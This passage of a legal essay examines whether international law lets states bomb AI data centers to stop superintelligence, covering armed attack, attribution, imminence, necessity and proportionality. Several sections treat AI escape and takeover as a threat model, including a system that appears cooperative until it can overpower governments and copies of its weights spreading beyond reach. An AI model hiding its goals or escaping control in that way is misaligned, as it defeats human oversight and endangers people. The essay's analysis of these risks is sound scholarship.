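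Most of Buchan's cases start with a state using a system against or inside another state. In one, a state hides AI software in a foreign nuclear facility, a technician accidentally releases it, and it damages computers elsewhere. Buchan holds the state responsible because it should have expected that such a program might escape. This differs from a model escaping from a laboratory at home, because the state had already broken into someone else's network. A closer case is a cyber-defense system that a state runs only on its own networks, and that malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. If the state should have expected this, Buchan would hold it responsible for a use of force, and the same could apply to a government's own model that escaped and attacked computers abroad. But the principle can't cover every accident. If a state used force whenever a dangerous activity at home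 foreseeably hurt people abroad, the Soviet Union would have used force against much of Europe when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and no government thought it had.

### Whose attack it would be

A state is responsible for its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. In Case A, the state would still be responsible for launching the army's superintelligence if it struck targets that the army's commanders had not chosen.

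A company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state, but it is if the company exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda admitted to the International Court of Justice that it had trained and supported a Congolese rebel group. The court did not attribute the group's conduct to Uganda, because it found no proof that Uganda controlled how the group's leader used this help. In Case B the government has usually done less than Uganda did. It has let a company operate, and perhaps bought its products. The company's conduct would be attributed to the state if the government took over the laboratory or began to direct the work.

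The government in Case B is still responsible for failing to act, but that failure is not an armed attack either. In 1986, the International Court of Justice relied on a General Assembly declaration under which states must not acquiesce in organized activities on their territory that are directed toward terrorist acts in another state. The Court listed this duty among the rules on less grave forms of force. A reckless AI company is not directing its work toward terrorist acts, so a government that tolerates it has done something less serious.

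### Private attackers

If no state is responsible, building a superintelligence could be an armed attack only if a private actor can commit one by itself. Whether self-defense covers such attacks is among the most disputed questions in this area of law.

Article 51 refers to an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations" but does not specify who the attacker must be. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 9 July 2004* (2004) concerned the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, which Israel defended as a measure against terrorism. The Court described the right of self-defence as arising from an "armed attack by one State against another State". It concluded that Article 51 had no relevance because Israel did not claim that a foreign state was behind the attacks.

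Another reason they gave was that the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled. In their view, this made the situation different from the one the Security Council had in mind when it referred to self-defense after the September 11, 2001 attacks. If only states could commit armed attacks, the comparison would have been unnecessary. A writer in Justice, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that the passage is ambiguous and that states can invoke self-defense against non-state actors. Several judges also objected to the passage at the time.

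The following year, the International Court of Justice had another chance to settle the question but did not. Uganda had invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo, claiming self-defense against a rebel group that attacked it from Congolese territory. The Court could not attribute the attacks to the Congolese government, so it found that Uganda had no right of self-defense against the Congo. It said it did not need to decide whether international law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". Two judges wrote separately that the Court should have decided this, and that this right of self-defense exists.

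Many governments have since acted as if the right of self-defense covers attacks by non-state groups, at least terrorist ones. Extending it to AI takes two further steps, the first of which is to treat a machine as the attacker. Irregular forces are made up of people with purposes, so lawyers can easily describe what they do as an attack. An escaped AI system might plan and kill as deliberately as a militia, or it might spread harm more as a virus does, without anything like a purpose. A pandemic can kill millions of people without being an armed attack. Nobody knows which of these an escaped superintelligence would resemble, but the standard argument that it could cause extinction assumes it would have goals, which favors treating it as an attacker.

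The other step is to justify force in the country where the attacker is located. A strike on an escaped system would hit computers in a country that may have had nothing to do with it. A right of self-defense against the attacker does not obviously include a right to bomb a country that did not choose to host it. States that claim such a right usually add that the host country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, a doctrine that many other states reject.

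A company training a model has not attacked anyone, unlike a terrorist group that has killed thousands. Extending self-defense to cover private attackers therefore does not justify striking a reckless company, though advocates sometimes treat it as if it did.

### Reckless development as transboundary harm

International law has rules for lawful, useful activities that could do terrible damage across a border, such as operating dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. These rules fit Case B much better than the law on armed attacks does.

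In an early example, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulfur fumes over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It awarded damages and set limits on how the smelter could operate. The remedy came from the government that had allowed the activity, and other countries would want the same in Case B.

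In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, included the wider duty to prevent transboundary harm in a set of draft articles. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but parts of them reflect customary law. They define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which is how the less alarmed forecasters see superintelligence. The country where the activity takes place must require permission for it, assess the danger, and take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. It must also notify and consult the countries likely to be harmed. The duty is one of due diligence, so a government that has done everything it reasonably could has not broken it even if the disaster happens.

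If these rules applied to AI, a government that had only let its companies race to build superintelligence would still have to license dangerous training runs, test for loss of control, and tell other governments what it had found. It is uncertain how far the rules do apply, because the Commission limited its draft to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. The draft might cover an escaped system that shut down power grids, but probably not one that manipulated voters.

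The rules don't give other countries a veto or allow them to use force. If consultations fail, the country of origin may go ahead, as long as it takes the others' interests into account. A country that fears the activity can protest, or bring a claim if a court has jurisdiction. If the other government has broken the law, it can also take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement. The Commission's separate articles on state responsibility prohibit countermeasures that involve force.

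The aftermath of Chernobyl shows how governments use these remedies in practice. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, when the radioactive cloud was already over neighboring countries. No country took the Soviet Union to court, let alone claimed a right of self-defense. Within five months governments had agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.

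This model is weak because it was built for disasters that people survive. After extinction, compensation is worthless and nobody is left to negotiate the next treaty. A right to notice does little for a country that believes a superintelligence must not be built at all. Someone who accepts the MIRI paper's claim that humanity could not recover from a failure has good reason to think these rules inadequate. But their inadequacy doesn't create a right to strike, because the ban on force has no exception for dangers that other law handles badly.

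### The duty to regulate

A stronger version of the preventive approach would make a government's inaction unlawful before anything has gone wrong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action where delay could have irreversible results. They also rely on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Since experts broadly agree that the risk is above zero, and the harm would be total, they conclude that governments must regulate AI.

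This argument works equally well whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 50%, so it avoids the dispute over probability that makes the rest of the subject so difficult. It would also fill a gap, since Druzin and colleagues point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses extinction.

The argument assumes that the precautionary principle binds every state, which is doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal contours. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said only that there was a trend toward making it part of customary law. Relying on the right to life is also a problem, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and what a government owes to people abroad is less settled. The argument is therefore strongest for a government's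 duty to its own citizens. Recent law has moved somewhat in the argument's direction. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. By analogy, a state might be responsible for failing to regulate private AI laboratories.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, the government in Case B is breaking the law, and others may demand that it stop. That helps people who want AI development halted, but it doesn't make the breach an armed attack. The precautionary principle doesn't justify strikes either, because bombing a nuclear-armed state also risks irreversible harm of unknown probability, and the principle applies equally to that risk.

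### Whether humanity can be the victim

Even if building a superintelligence were an armed attack, some state would have to be its victim. Under customary law, as the International Court of Justice stated in 1986, one state may use force on behalf of another only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. A state may not go to another's defense based on its own assessment that the other has been attacked.

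The International Court of Justice checked these conditions against what governments had done at the time. It noted that American operations against Nicaragua began in 1981, but El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or disclose its request for help, until August 1984. Honduras and Costa Rica, which the United States also claimed to be defending, never mentioned an armed attack or collective self-defense in their communications to the Court. The United States had not sent the Security Council the report that the Charter requires. The judges took all this as evidence that nobody had really believed there was an armed attack.

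These conditions seem easy to meet in the AI case, but meeting them would not make building a superintelligence an armed attack. If the danger is real, it threatens every country, and it would not be hard to find one willing to say so and ask the great powers for help. A state that feared for its own population would not need to be asked, since it could claim to be defending itself. But even if a hundred governments declared themselves victims of a training run in another country, a court would still ask what force anyone had used against them.

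Some advocates may therefore argue that the victim is humanity as a whole, and that any state may defend it. But humanity isn't a member of the United Nations and has no government that could declare an attack or ask for help. The General Assembly, the nearest thing to its representative, can recommend measures but cannot order force. Acting in humanity's name would not help a state either. In 1985 the US Congress accused the Nicaraguan government of breaking promises it had made to the Organization of American States. The International Court of Justice answered that, even if the United States could act in the organization's place, it could hardly use methods that the organization itself could not use.

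A better legal basis for the idea is the obligations that each state owes to all the others (obligations *erga omnes*). The ban on genocide is the standard example. Every state has a legal interest in these obligations, whether or not a breach has harmed it. This is why The Gambia, in West Africa, could bring a case against Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya. If there is a duty not to endanger the whole species, it would be a natural candidate for this category.

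But a legal interest doesn't give a state the right to use force. In the wall opinion, the International Court of Justice found that Israel had violated obligations of this kind. It said other states must not recognize the illegal situation or help maintain it, and must see that obstacles to Palestinian self-determination are removed, "while respecting the United Nations Charter". The Charter bans the use of force, and that ban is also an obligation owed to everyone, so a state that bombed a data center to protect humanity would itself be violating such an obligation.

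The idea is stranger still because the target state's own people would be among the potential victims. In an ordinary war of collective self-defense, the victims live in one country and the attackers in another. If an American laboratory were building a lethal superintelligence, 340 million Americans would be both its intended beneficiaries and its potential victims. Foreign governments would be defending Americans from an American company by bombing the United States, and some Americans would die in the strike. The US government, which speaks for them in international law, would not have asked for this. American opponents of AI could not invite the strike either. The International Court of Justice rejected intervention at the request of a state's domestic opposition, because little would remain of the principle of non-intervention if anyone but the government could invite foreign forces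 in.

The rules on declarations and requests exist to stop powerful states from inventing victims as a pretext for war. If nearly every government in the world declared itself in danger from one holdout, that risk would be small, and insisting on the formalities could fairly be called pedantic. But there would still be no armed attack, and a world that united would have better options than a strained reading of Article 51.

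### How the three cases come out

Building a superintelligence to dominate others (Case A) is not an armed attack, for the same reason that building a bomber is not. The state commits an armed attack if it uses the finished system against a rival and the system kills many people or destroys a great deal of property. Intention, causation and attribution would then be fairly easy to establish. But a superintelligence might not need violence. It could ruin a rival's economy, or win over its officials and voters, and the rival could lose its independence without suffering an armed attack. The law of self-defense gives little help to a government that fears this outcome, which may be one reason why *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the great powers to resort to sabotage.

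Reckless development by a company (Case B) isn't an armed attack, however likely extinction is. A higher estimate of that risk makes the recklessness worse and may make the government's failure to regulate a clear breach of the duty to prevent harm, but it doesn't make the company an arm of the state or its work a use of force. The hardest variant is one in which the government agreed that extinction was nearly certain and told the company to continue. That government would have both control and something close to intent, so it would be reasonable to call releasing the system an attack on other countries.

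An escaped system that is killing people (Case C) comes closest to an armed attack. If a state's forces launched it against another country, that state has probably committed an armed attack, even if the system went far beyond its orders. If a company lost control of it, the answer depends on the unsettled law about private attackers and on whether a machine can be one. A right of self-defense is at least plausible in Case C, but it would arise only once the harm was under way or about to begin. If people like Yudkowsky are right, that would be too late to save anyone.

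## How early a state may strike: imminence and necessity

An advocate of airstrikes could concede that training a superintelligence is not an armed attack and still claim self-defense, arguing that a threatened state may act before the finished system attacks people. Many governments accept that a country need not always wait to be attacked, but they disagree about how early it may act. Justifying the bombing of a data center would require allowing a strike unusually far ahead of the expected attack, probably by months and perhaps by years.

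### The Charter's wording and the *Caroline*

The strictest reading of Article 51 takes the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), quotes the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who thought that Article 51 excludes preventive force despite any shortcomings of the Charter system. Dinstein would still let a state respond to an attack that had started but not yet done damage, such as missiles already in the air. The 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, also favor a strict reading. Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), quotes their ministers' 2019 statement that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

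The best argument for this view is that other governments can usually see whether an attack has begun, whereas an intention to attack is something the accuser alleges. Weaker states have the most to fear from such allegations. The drawback is that a victim may have to suffer the first strike. Thomas Franck, an American scholar whom Leys also quotes, thought that no law should force states to await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike". If the extinction argument is right, a superintelligence's first strike would be decisive.

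A more permissive rule comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, militia under British command crossed into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathizers were using to help the rebels. They set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people. Britain claimed self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His phrase became the usual test for anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun.

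The incident fits the test badly because the rebellion was already under way and the British commander wanted to cut off the rebels' supplies. Since supplying rebels is not an armed attack in modern law, Britain might have no right of self-defense today.

Webster's formula lets a state strike before it is attacked but leaves little room for guesswork. It also explains why time matters. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats imminence as a sign that only force will work. If an attack is minutes away, there is no time for talks or sanctions, but if it is a year away, there usually is. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made the same point in 1625. He wrote that nobody may kill a man for forming a plot or preparing poison if the danger can be avoided another way, since delay leaves time for remedies and lucky accidents.

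Britain has long accepted self-defense against imminent attacks, as have many other states and scholars, but it is still disputed whether customary law allows it. Roscini thinks that if it does, lawyers must apply the imminence condition very strictly, requiring that the attack be unavoidable and too close to leave any alternative. Heller is sympathetic to the *Caroline* rule allowing such self-defense in an age of hypersonic missiles, but he doubts that it is settled law and points out that even an absurd rule can bind states.

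### The last window of opportunity

After September 11, 2001, and the Bush administration's 2002 doctrine of pre-emption, some Western lawyers argued that a state's right to strike first should not depend on how soon the attack would come. Michael Schmitt's *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003) gives the best-known version of this view. It holds that a state may strike during its last chance to defend itself effectively, provided that the other side has "irrevocably committed itself to attack" and the attack is almost certain to come. Suppose an enemy has decided to fire a missile next month and will move it tonight into a tunnel that no bomb can reach. The victim may strike tonight under Schmitt's test, though it would probably have to wait under Webster's formula.

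This has become known as the "last window of opportunity" test. The best argument for it is that a right of self-defense is worthless if it begins only when defense has become impossible. Schmitt wrote that it would be absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could have prevented the attack.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a looser version in 2012 in a set of principles on attacks by non-state groups. Principle 8 lists factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent, including how immediate and probable it is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be later chances to act with less harm to others. Under this principle, a state may find an attack imminent without knowing where it will happen or what form it will take, if there is a "reasonable and objective basis" for expecting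 it.

The US State Department's legal adviser publicly endorsed this approach in 2016. Britain followed in January 2017. In *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, Attorney General Jeremy Wright adopted Bethlehem's factors for terrorist attacks. He said that plotters with phones and homemade explosives do not gather visibly on the horizon as troops do. But he said Britain does not accept force used "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”*, published in response, criticised him for blurring two very different interpretations of imminence and leaving the British position less clear than before.

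In his Opinio Juris article, Heller counts Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel as supporters of the last-window test, and the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement as opponents. The movement's statement doesn't mention the test, so a count of 120 to four slightly overstates the explicit opposition. But states that oppose any reinterpretation of Article 51 can hardly accept this one, and four states can't change customary law over the objections of most of the others. Heller is therefore probably right that the test is not the law. It still matters because it is the most permissive standard that serious lawyers have defended, and if the case for bombing data centers fails under it, the case fails under the stricter rules too.

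### The argument from a silent superintelligence

The strongest case for an early strike on an AI project is that the last effective chance to act would come during training, before there was any attack to observe. A superintelligence might be able to overpower every government, and if it meant to, it would have good reason to seem cooperative until it could. Its attack might come without warning, at a point when no defense would work. During training, the project depends on thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can see. Once training ends, someone could copy the weights to other computers, or the system could copy itself, and no airstrike could be sure of destroying every copy.

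This closely resembles Schmitt's argument in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute after Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Schmitt wrote that Iran could assemble a bomb unseen and then store it underground, almost beyond reach. He also thought a state has more leeway when the consequences of being wrong are "undeniably existential". If that is true when one country faces destruction, it should be even more true when all of humanity does.

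Bethlehem's Principle 8 seems to help as well. Under it, not knowing how a superintelligence would kill everyone would not matter, provided there was a reasonable and objective basis for expecting the attack. Nobody who expects such an attack can say how it would happen, and critics often treat this as a weakness in the prediction.

### What is missing during a training run

The last-window test requires a future armed attack, so an advocate of force has to identify one. In Case A, a state determined to dominate its rivals might use the finished system to kill people in another country. In Case B, the reckless company's disaster would be an accident, so there is probably no armed attack to anticipate.

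To show intent, Schmitt requires an irrevocable commitment to attack. A government that wants to dominate its rivals may mean only to intimidate them, or may not have decided what to do with its AI system. In his 2025 article, Schmitt inferred Iran's intent from decades of statements by its leaders that Israel would be destroyed. Rivalry over AI, including talk of winning a race, is much weaker evidence of intent to attack.

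In Case B no person intends an attack. An advocate could answer that the machine is the future attacker, and that commitment matters because it means nobody will change their mind. A system that nobody can control would meet that condition better than any general could. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fit a system still in training. Its developers can stop the run, or finish it and lock the weights away, so the danger becomes irrevocable only when someone releases the system or it escapes. And if nobody can tell what goals a system has, nobody can show that it is committed to killing people.

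In 2022, Schmitt rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine and listed the ability to mount an armed attack as an essential element of anticipatory self-defense. Three years later, he thought it "not unreasonable" to count the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire that ability. It is unclear how soon or how likely the acquisition must be, and Heller objects that a test this elastic can excuse almost anything.

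Imminence and necessity are harder to judge for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and estimate how much more work a bomb would take. There is no comparable way to measure whether a training run, or the one after it, will produce a superintelligence, and computing power is a rough guide at best.

Schmitt's standard requires that an attack be almost certain. Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% would arguably meet it if the estimate applied to the particular project in question. Estimates of 5% or 10% would not, and they cover AI development as a whole over many years, so the probability for a single run must usually be lower. Bethlehem's list seems to offer a stronger case for force, because it considers the scale of the harm as well as its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected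 deaths. But Bethlehem's factors are meant to establish whether an armed attack is imminent, and Jeremy Wright confined their use to cases with "clear evidence" that someone is planning and directing one. A high number of expected deaths isn't evidence that anyone is planning an attack.

The argument for striking early against AI is strongest on whether a state would have a later chance to act. If a finished system can hide and copy itself, waiting could be fatal. But the argument still depends on a disputed forecast that AI will go from manageable to uncontrollable too quickly for anyone to notice. If weaker systems first caused serious but limited disasters, governments would have later chances to act, with better evidence and probably more allies.

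Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen wrote the only legal analysis to address a rival's AI development directly, published in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They found it "extremely unlikely" that China's program could count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about strategic competition, not extinction, so they did not consider the argument from a silent superintelligence, but their conclusion applies to the milder versions of Case A.

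### A right to bomb every large data center

If a court accepted all of this, the argument would cover any training run large enough to be dangerous, since nobody can identify the lethal one in advance. If the owner rebuilt the data center after a strike, the state would again have the right to strike. As algorithms improved, smaller facilities would also qualify as targets. Because a chip factory is easier to find than the chips it has sold, someone would eventually argue that the last chance to act was at the factory.

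An imminent threat is usually temporary. Either the invasion comes or the troops withdraw, and the right of anticipatory self-defense ends. The danger of superintelligence would last as long as anyone knew how to build it, and so would the right to strike. If a permanent danger calls for permanent enforcement, as advocates could argue, that is a reason for a treaty with agreed limits and inspectors, because self-defense leaves each government to judge its own case.

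Every state would also have this right. If American and Chinese companies were both training dangerous systems, each country could lawfully bomb the other's data centers. In general, as Schmitt notes in his Lieber Institute article, a state has no right to defend itself against lawful self-defense. Each country could therefore lawfully attack the other, and neither could lawfully resist, which can't be a workable rule.

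The test also gives some states more latitude than others. Heller asks whether a state with few bunker-busting bombs may strike earlier than the United States, because its window to act closes sooner. By that logic, a country with a weak air force would have the broadest right to attack data centers, even though it would be the least able to do so.

### Letting a machine judge when to strike

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose dropping the requirement of imminence by relying on AI forecasts. They consider AI as the defender rather than the danger. They assume that governments will one day let "embodied" AI, meaning an advanced system built into a robot, choose a course of action without human supervision, and they would allow it to authorize force against a latent threat that is not imminent.

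Grimal and Pollard address a familiar problem: a state that acts in 2021 against an attack that may come in 2029 can hardly call force a last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. They would apply the test of necessity at the forecast moment of attack. An AI system would work through every possible course of events, as a chess engine works through a game, and determine whether force would be the last resort in 2029. If events had passed a "point of no return", and acting sooner would probably do less harm, the system could act in 2021. Its calculation would also include the war's aftermath.

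Much of the force they have in mind is indirect. A state might use propaganda to turn a hostile government's population against it, which they call "self-defense by proxy". They admit that the proposal is highly controversial and that a new customary rule would need supporting state practice.

Unlike a chess engine, a government forecasting a war eight years away cannot see the whole board and does not know the rules. A system good enough to foresee every route to war should also be able to find a peaceful way out in the years that remain, which undermines the proposal. Roscini, who assesses the use of AI in self-defense more generally, says that preventive force has "no basis whatsoever" in Article 51 or in state practice. He thinks predictive systems could help leaders test alternatives to force but doubts that anyone can turn ideas such as reasonableness into code. His claim that AI cannot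 reason abstractly is out of date, but his point that assessing necessity, unlike applying a speed limit, involves a value judgment does not depend on what AI can do.

Using advanced AI to decide when to start a war has another drawback for a government that fears superintelligence, because the government would be relying on a technology it considers too opaque to trust.

### Whether anything short of force would work

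Defensive force must be necessary even against an imminent attack. This requirement is separate from the "state of necessity", which can excuse a state for breaking other international obligations. Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defenses among the peaceful alternatives to force. A state need not try each one first, but it must reasonably expect that they would fail. Schmitt was stricter in 2003, arguing that a state acting before an attack must be certain beyond reasonable doubt that other measures, including any from the Security Council, would not work.

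In Case B the most obvious alternative to force is for the company's own government to close the project. Before striking, foreign governments would have to ask that government to do so, giving it evidence and a deadline. They could also ask for inspectors, who could verify what a data center was training without damaging it. No international agency does this for AI yet, so a government could claim that inspection is unavailable, but that claim is weak if it has never proposed inspections.

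Chip controls work best before a developer has its chips, and sanctions may take years to hurt. An appeal to the Security Council might succeed against a smaller country that no veto-holder wanted to protect.

A state might also sabotage a project without using force. Corn and Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute volume that the United States could probably corrupt Chinese developers' training data without violating the ban on force. Depending on its purpose and effects, this might still be unlawful intervention in China's affairs. It might also provoke retaliation or produce a system more dangerous than the original. But if sabotage would delay a project for long enough, it would be hard to argue that bombing the project was necessary.

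Fewer of these alternatives remain as a project advances, which creates a dilemma for advocates of strikes. When a country starts building a large cluster, the stage at which Yudkowsky's 2023 article called for governments to act, almost every peaceful measure is still available. By the last weeks of a training run few are, but the evidence that the run will produce a superintelligence may be no better than before. The last-window argument in general faces the same problem, because the earlier the window closes, the more a state must do before then to show that nothing else would have worked.

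A state that wants to strike also has the alternative of stopping its own work on superintelligence. A government that keeps racing can't credibly predict that its rivals would refuse a mutual halt, because it hasn't offered one. This could matter a great deal in Case A, where each side may be building mainly out of fear of the other. A coalition that had already shut down its own projects, as Yudkowsky proposed, would have a much stronger argument that force was necessary.

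In Case C, where an escaped system is already killing people, the presumption reverses. Roscini reports the view that an ongoing attack creates an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate. Even so, a host government might be able to switch off the affected computers faster than foreign aircraft could reach them. If copies of the system have spread to many countries, destroying one building would not stop the attack, so it would be hard to show that the strike was necessary.

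### Acting on a mistake

A state may honestly believe that an attack is coming and be wrong. Leys opens with a near miss from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 27, 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, which its officers had authority to use. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that they were not under attack and refused to consent.

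If the officers had fired, lawyers would disagree about how to judge them. Some hold that self-defense requires an actual or genuinely imminent attack, so force used by mistake is unlawful even if the mistake was reasonable. Others think a state that made an honest and reasonable mistake should be excused, as a person often would be in domestic criminal law. The International Court of Justice leaned toward the first view in its 2003 judgment on Iranian oil platforms, which called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Governments that accept anticipatory self-defense tend to describe a duty of care. Jeremy Wright adopted the formula that a state must judge the threat "in good faith and on the basis of sound evidence".

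The US strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan is the closest precedent for attacking a building after misjudging what it was used for. In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the factory with cruise missiles and told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense. Officials said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the US government never produced convincing proof that it made anything else. A state could easily make the same mistake about a data center, because one used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to forecast the weather.

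Good intelligence might settle what a data center is doing. But it is a theoretical question whether that work would produce a superintelligence, and whether the superintelligence would kill people, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. A government that acted on the highest estimate could be acting in good faith, but it would have trouble showing that its evidence was sound. Schmitt suggests in his Lieber Institute article that a side that makes threats should bear the risk that others misread them. This could apply to a state in Case A that had openly threatened its neighbors. A company in Case B has threatened nobody, even if its executives have warned that the technology could be catastrophic.

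Investigators could look for nerve gas in the soil at Al-Shifa, but after a strike on a training run nobody could find out what the unfinished system would have become. The attacker could always claim to have saved the world, and no later evidence would prove it wrong. Most of the checking would therefore have to happen before a strike. A government that took the duty of care seriously would publish its evidence, let skeptical experts examine it, and demand access to the data center before threatening to attack. A refusal by the owner would be a reason for suspicion, but it would not show that the system in training was a superintelligence.

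## Proportionality: weighing nuclear war against extinction

Even if a government had sound evidence that a rival was about to finish a superintelligence, and good reason to think that only bombing would stop it, the strike could do more harm than it prevented. The proportionality requirement is meant to rule out such strikes. In law, proportionality depends on what stopping the attack requires, while in ethics it depends on all the harm the war will probably do, including harm from the enemy's response. The difference matters here because the worst likely result of bombing a nuclear power's data center is the nuclear war that might follow.

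### What the law counts

The leading case on legal proportionality concerns Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988, after a mine damaged one of its warships in the Persian Gulf, the United States launched an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, several other vessels and aircraft, and two complexes of oil platforms. Iran sued only over the platforms, but the International Court of Justice (2003) said it could not "close its eyes to the scale of the whole operation". It found that neither the operation nor the attack on the platforms was a proportionate response to a single mine that had not sunk the ship or killed anyone.

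A court that followed this approach would judge a campaign against AI projects as a whole. An attacker would probably have to destroy radar and air defenses before bombing a data center in a major power, and might have to strike again when the owner rebuilt, so the court would count those attacks too.

The judgment seems to compare the size of the response with the size of the attack. According to Roscini, most scholars instead compare the response with the goal of stopping the attack, since a victim may need more force to stop an attack than the attacker used. If the test is size, an advocate of strikes could say that no response is too large when the expected attack is extinction. Roscini would answer that the defender of a state not yet attacked needs more than speculation about how the attack would unfold. The scale of the catastrophe hardly matters if the response is measured against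 the goal. A state that could end a training run by cutting a power line would not be allowed to destroy the building, whether the run threatens one city or everyone.

Comparing the response with its goal also excludes part of what advocates want strikes to achieve. Roscini notes that the goal can't be punishment or general deterrence, and Yudkowsky's coalition would destroy one rogue data center partly to deter anyone from building another. The coalition could answer that each strike also stops a real project, but any force beyond what that requires would need another justification.

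The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing escalation in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Some governments had argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate because it was so likely to escalate into a wider nuclear exchange. The Court held that proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, and saw no need "to embark upon the quantification of such risks". It said only that states considering a nuclear response should bear those risks in mind. A government's lawyers can therefore cite the opinion to show that the risk of escalation is relevant, but not to show how much weight it should have.

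That opinion concerned states that use nuclear weapons themselves. It is less clear whether a state that drops conventional bombs is legally responsible for its enemy's nuclear retaliation, since a nuclear reply to one airstrike would almost certainly be unlawful too. Ethically, the enemy's wrongdoing may reduce the attacker's share of the blame, but a government that foresaw the resulting deaths would still have to weigh them.

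### The break-even point

Suppose that a strike lowers the probability of human extinction by *d* and raises the probability of a full nuclear war by *q*. About 8 billion people are alive today, and the most common estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 5 billion deaths. On average, the strike then saves 8*d* billion lives and costs 5*q* billion. It breaks even when 8*d* = 5*q*, or

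*q* = 1.6*d*.

To be proportionate, the strike can add at most 1.6 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war for every point it takes off the risk of extinction. Deaths from the strike itself barely affect a calculation on this scale, though they would matter a great deal in other moral arguments.

The formula counts some people twice. If AI would have killed everyone anyway, a nuclear war that came first would kill 5 billion people who were going to die soon. If *r* is the risk of extinction that remains after the strike, and the war doesn't change that risk, the corrected formula is *q* = 1.6*d* / (1 − *r*). The table gives the results of both formulas for some illustrative cases.

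| Extinction risk without the strike | Share the strike removes | *d*, in points | Highest acceptable *q* | Corrected for double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | all | 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 10% | a tenth | 1 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 20% | a quarter | 5 | 8% | 9.4% |
| 50% | a quarter | 12.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 99% | half | 49.5 | 79% | any |

The top row uses the skeptics' estimate from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. On that estimate, they should reject bombing that would raise the risk of nuclear war by a fifth of a percentage point, even if it removed all the danger they see. In the bottom row, the corrected formula would justify even a strike that was certain to cause nuclear war, because a war that left 3 billion survivors would be better than near-certain extinction.

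One forum member wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%, as the writer did. The arithmetic supports the first claim, but the second depends on more than the probability of doom. Strikes that eliminated a 20% risk would be worth up to a 32% chance of nuclear war. The plan is insane at 20% only if bombing would remove little of the danger or make war very likely. The critic, who called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal, clearly expected war.

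A government would also have to choose whose probability to use. Another participant argued that people who know they are outliers among experts should be cautious about extreme action, even if they feel sure. Otherwise the most alarmed person with the power to act would decide for everyone. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this problem. If officials gave Yudkowsky's 95% a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise believed the risk was 1%, their average would be 10.4%. More than nine-tenths of it would come from the estimate they thought was probably wrong.

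### How many people a nuclear war would kill

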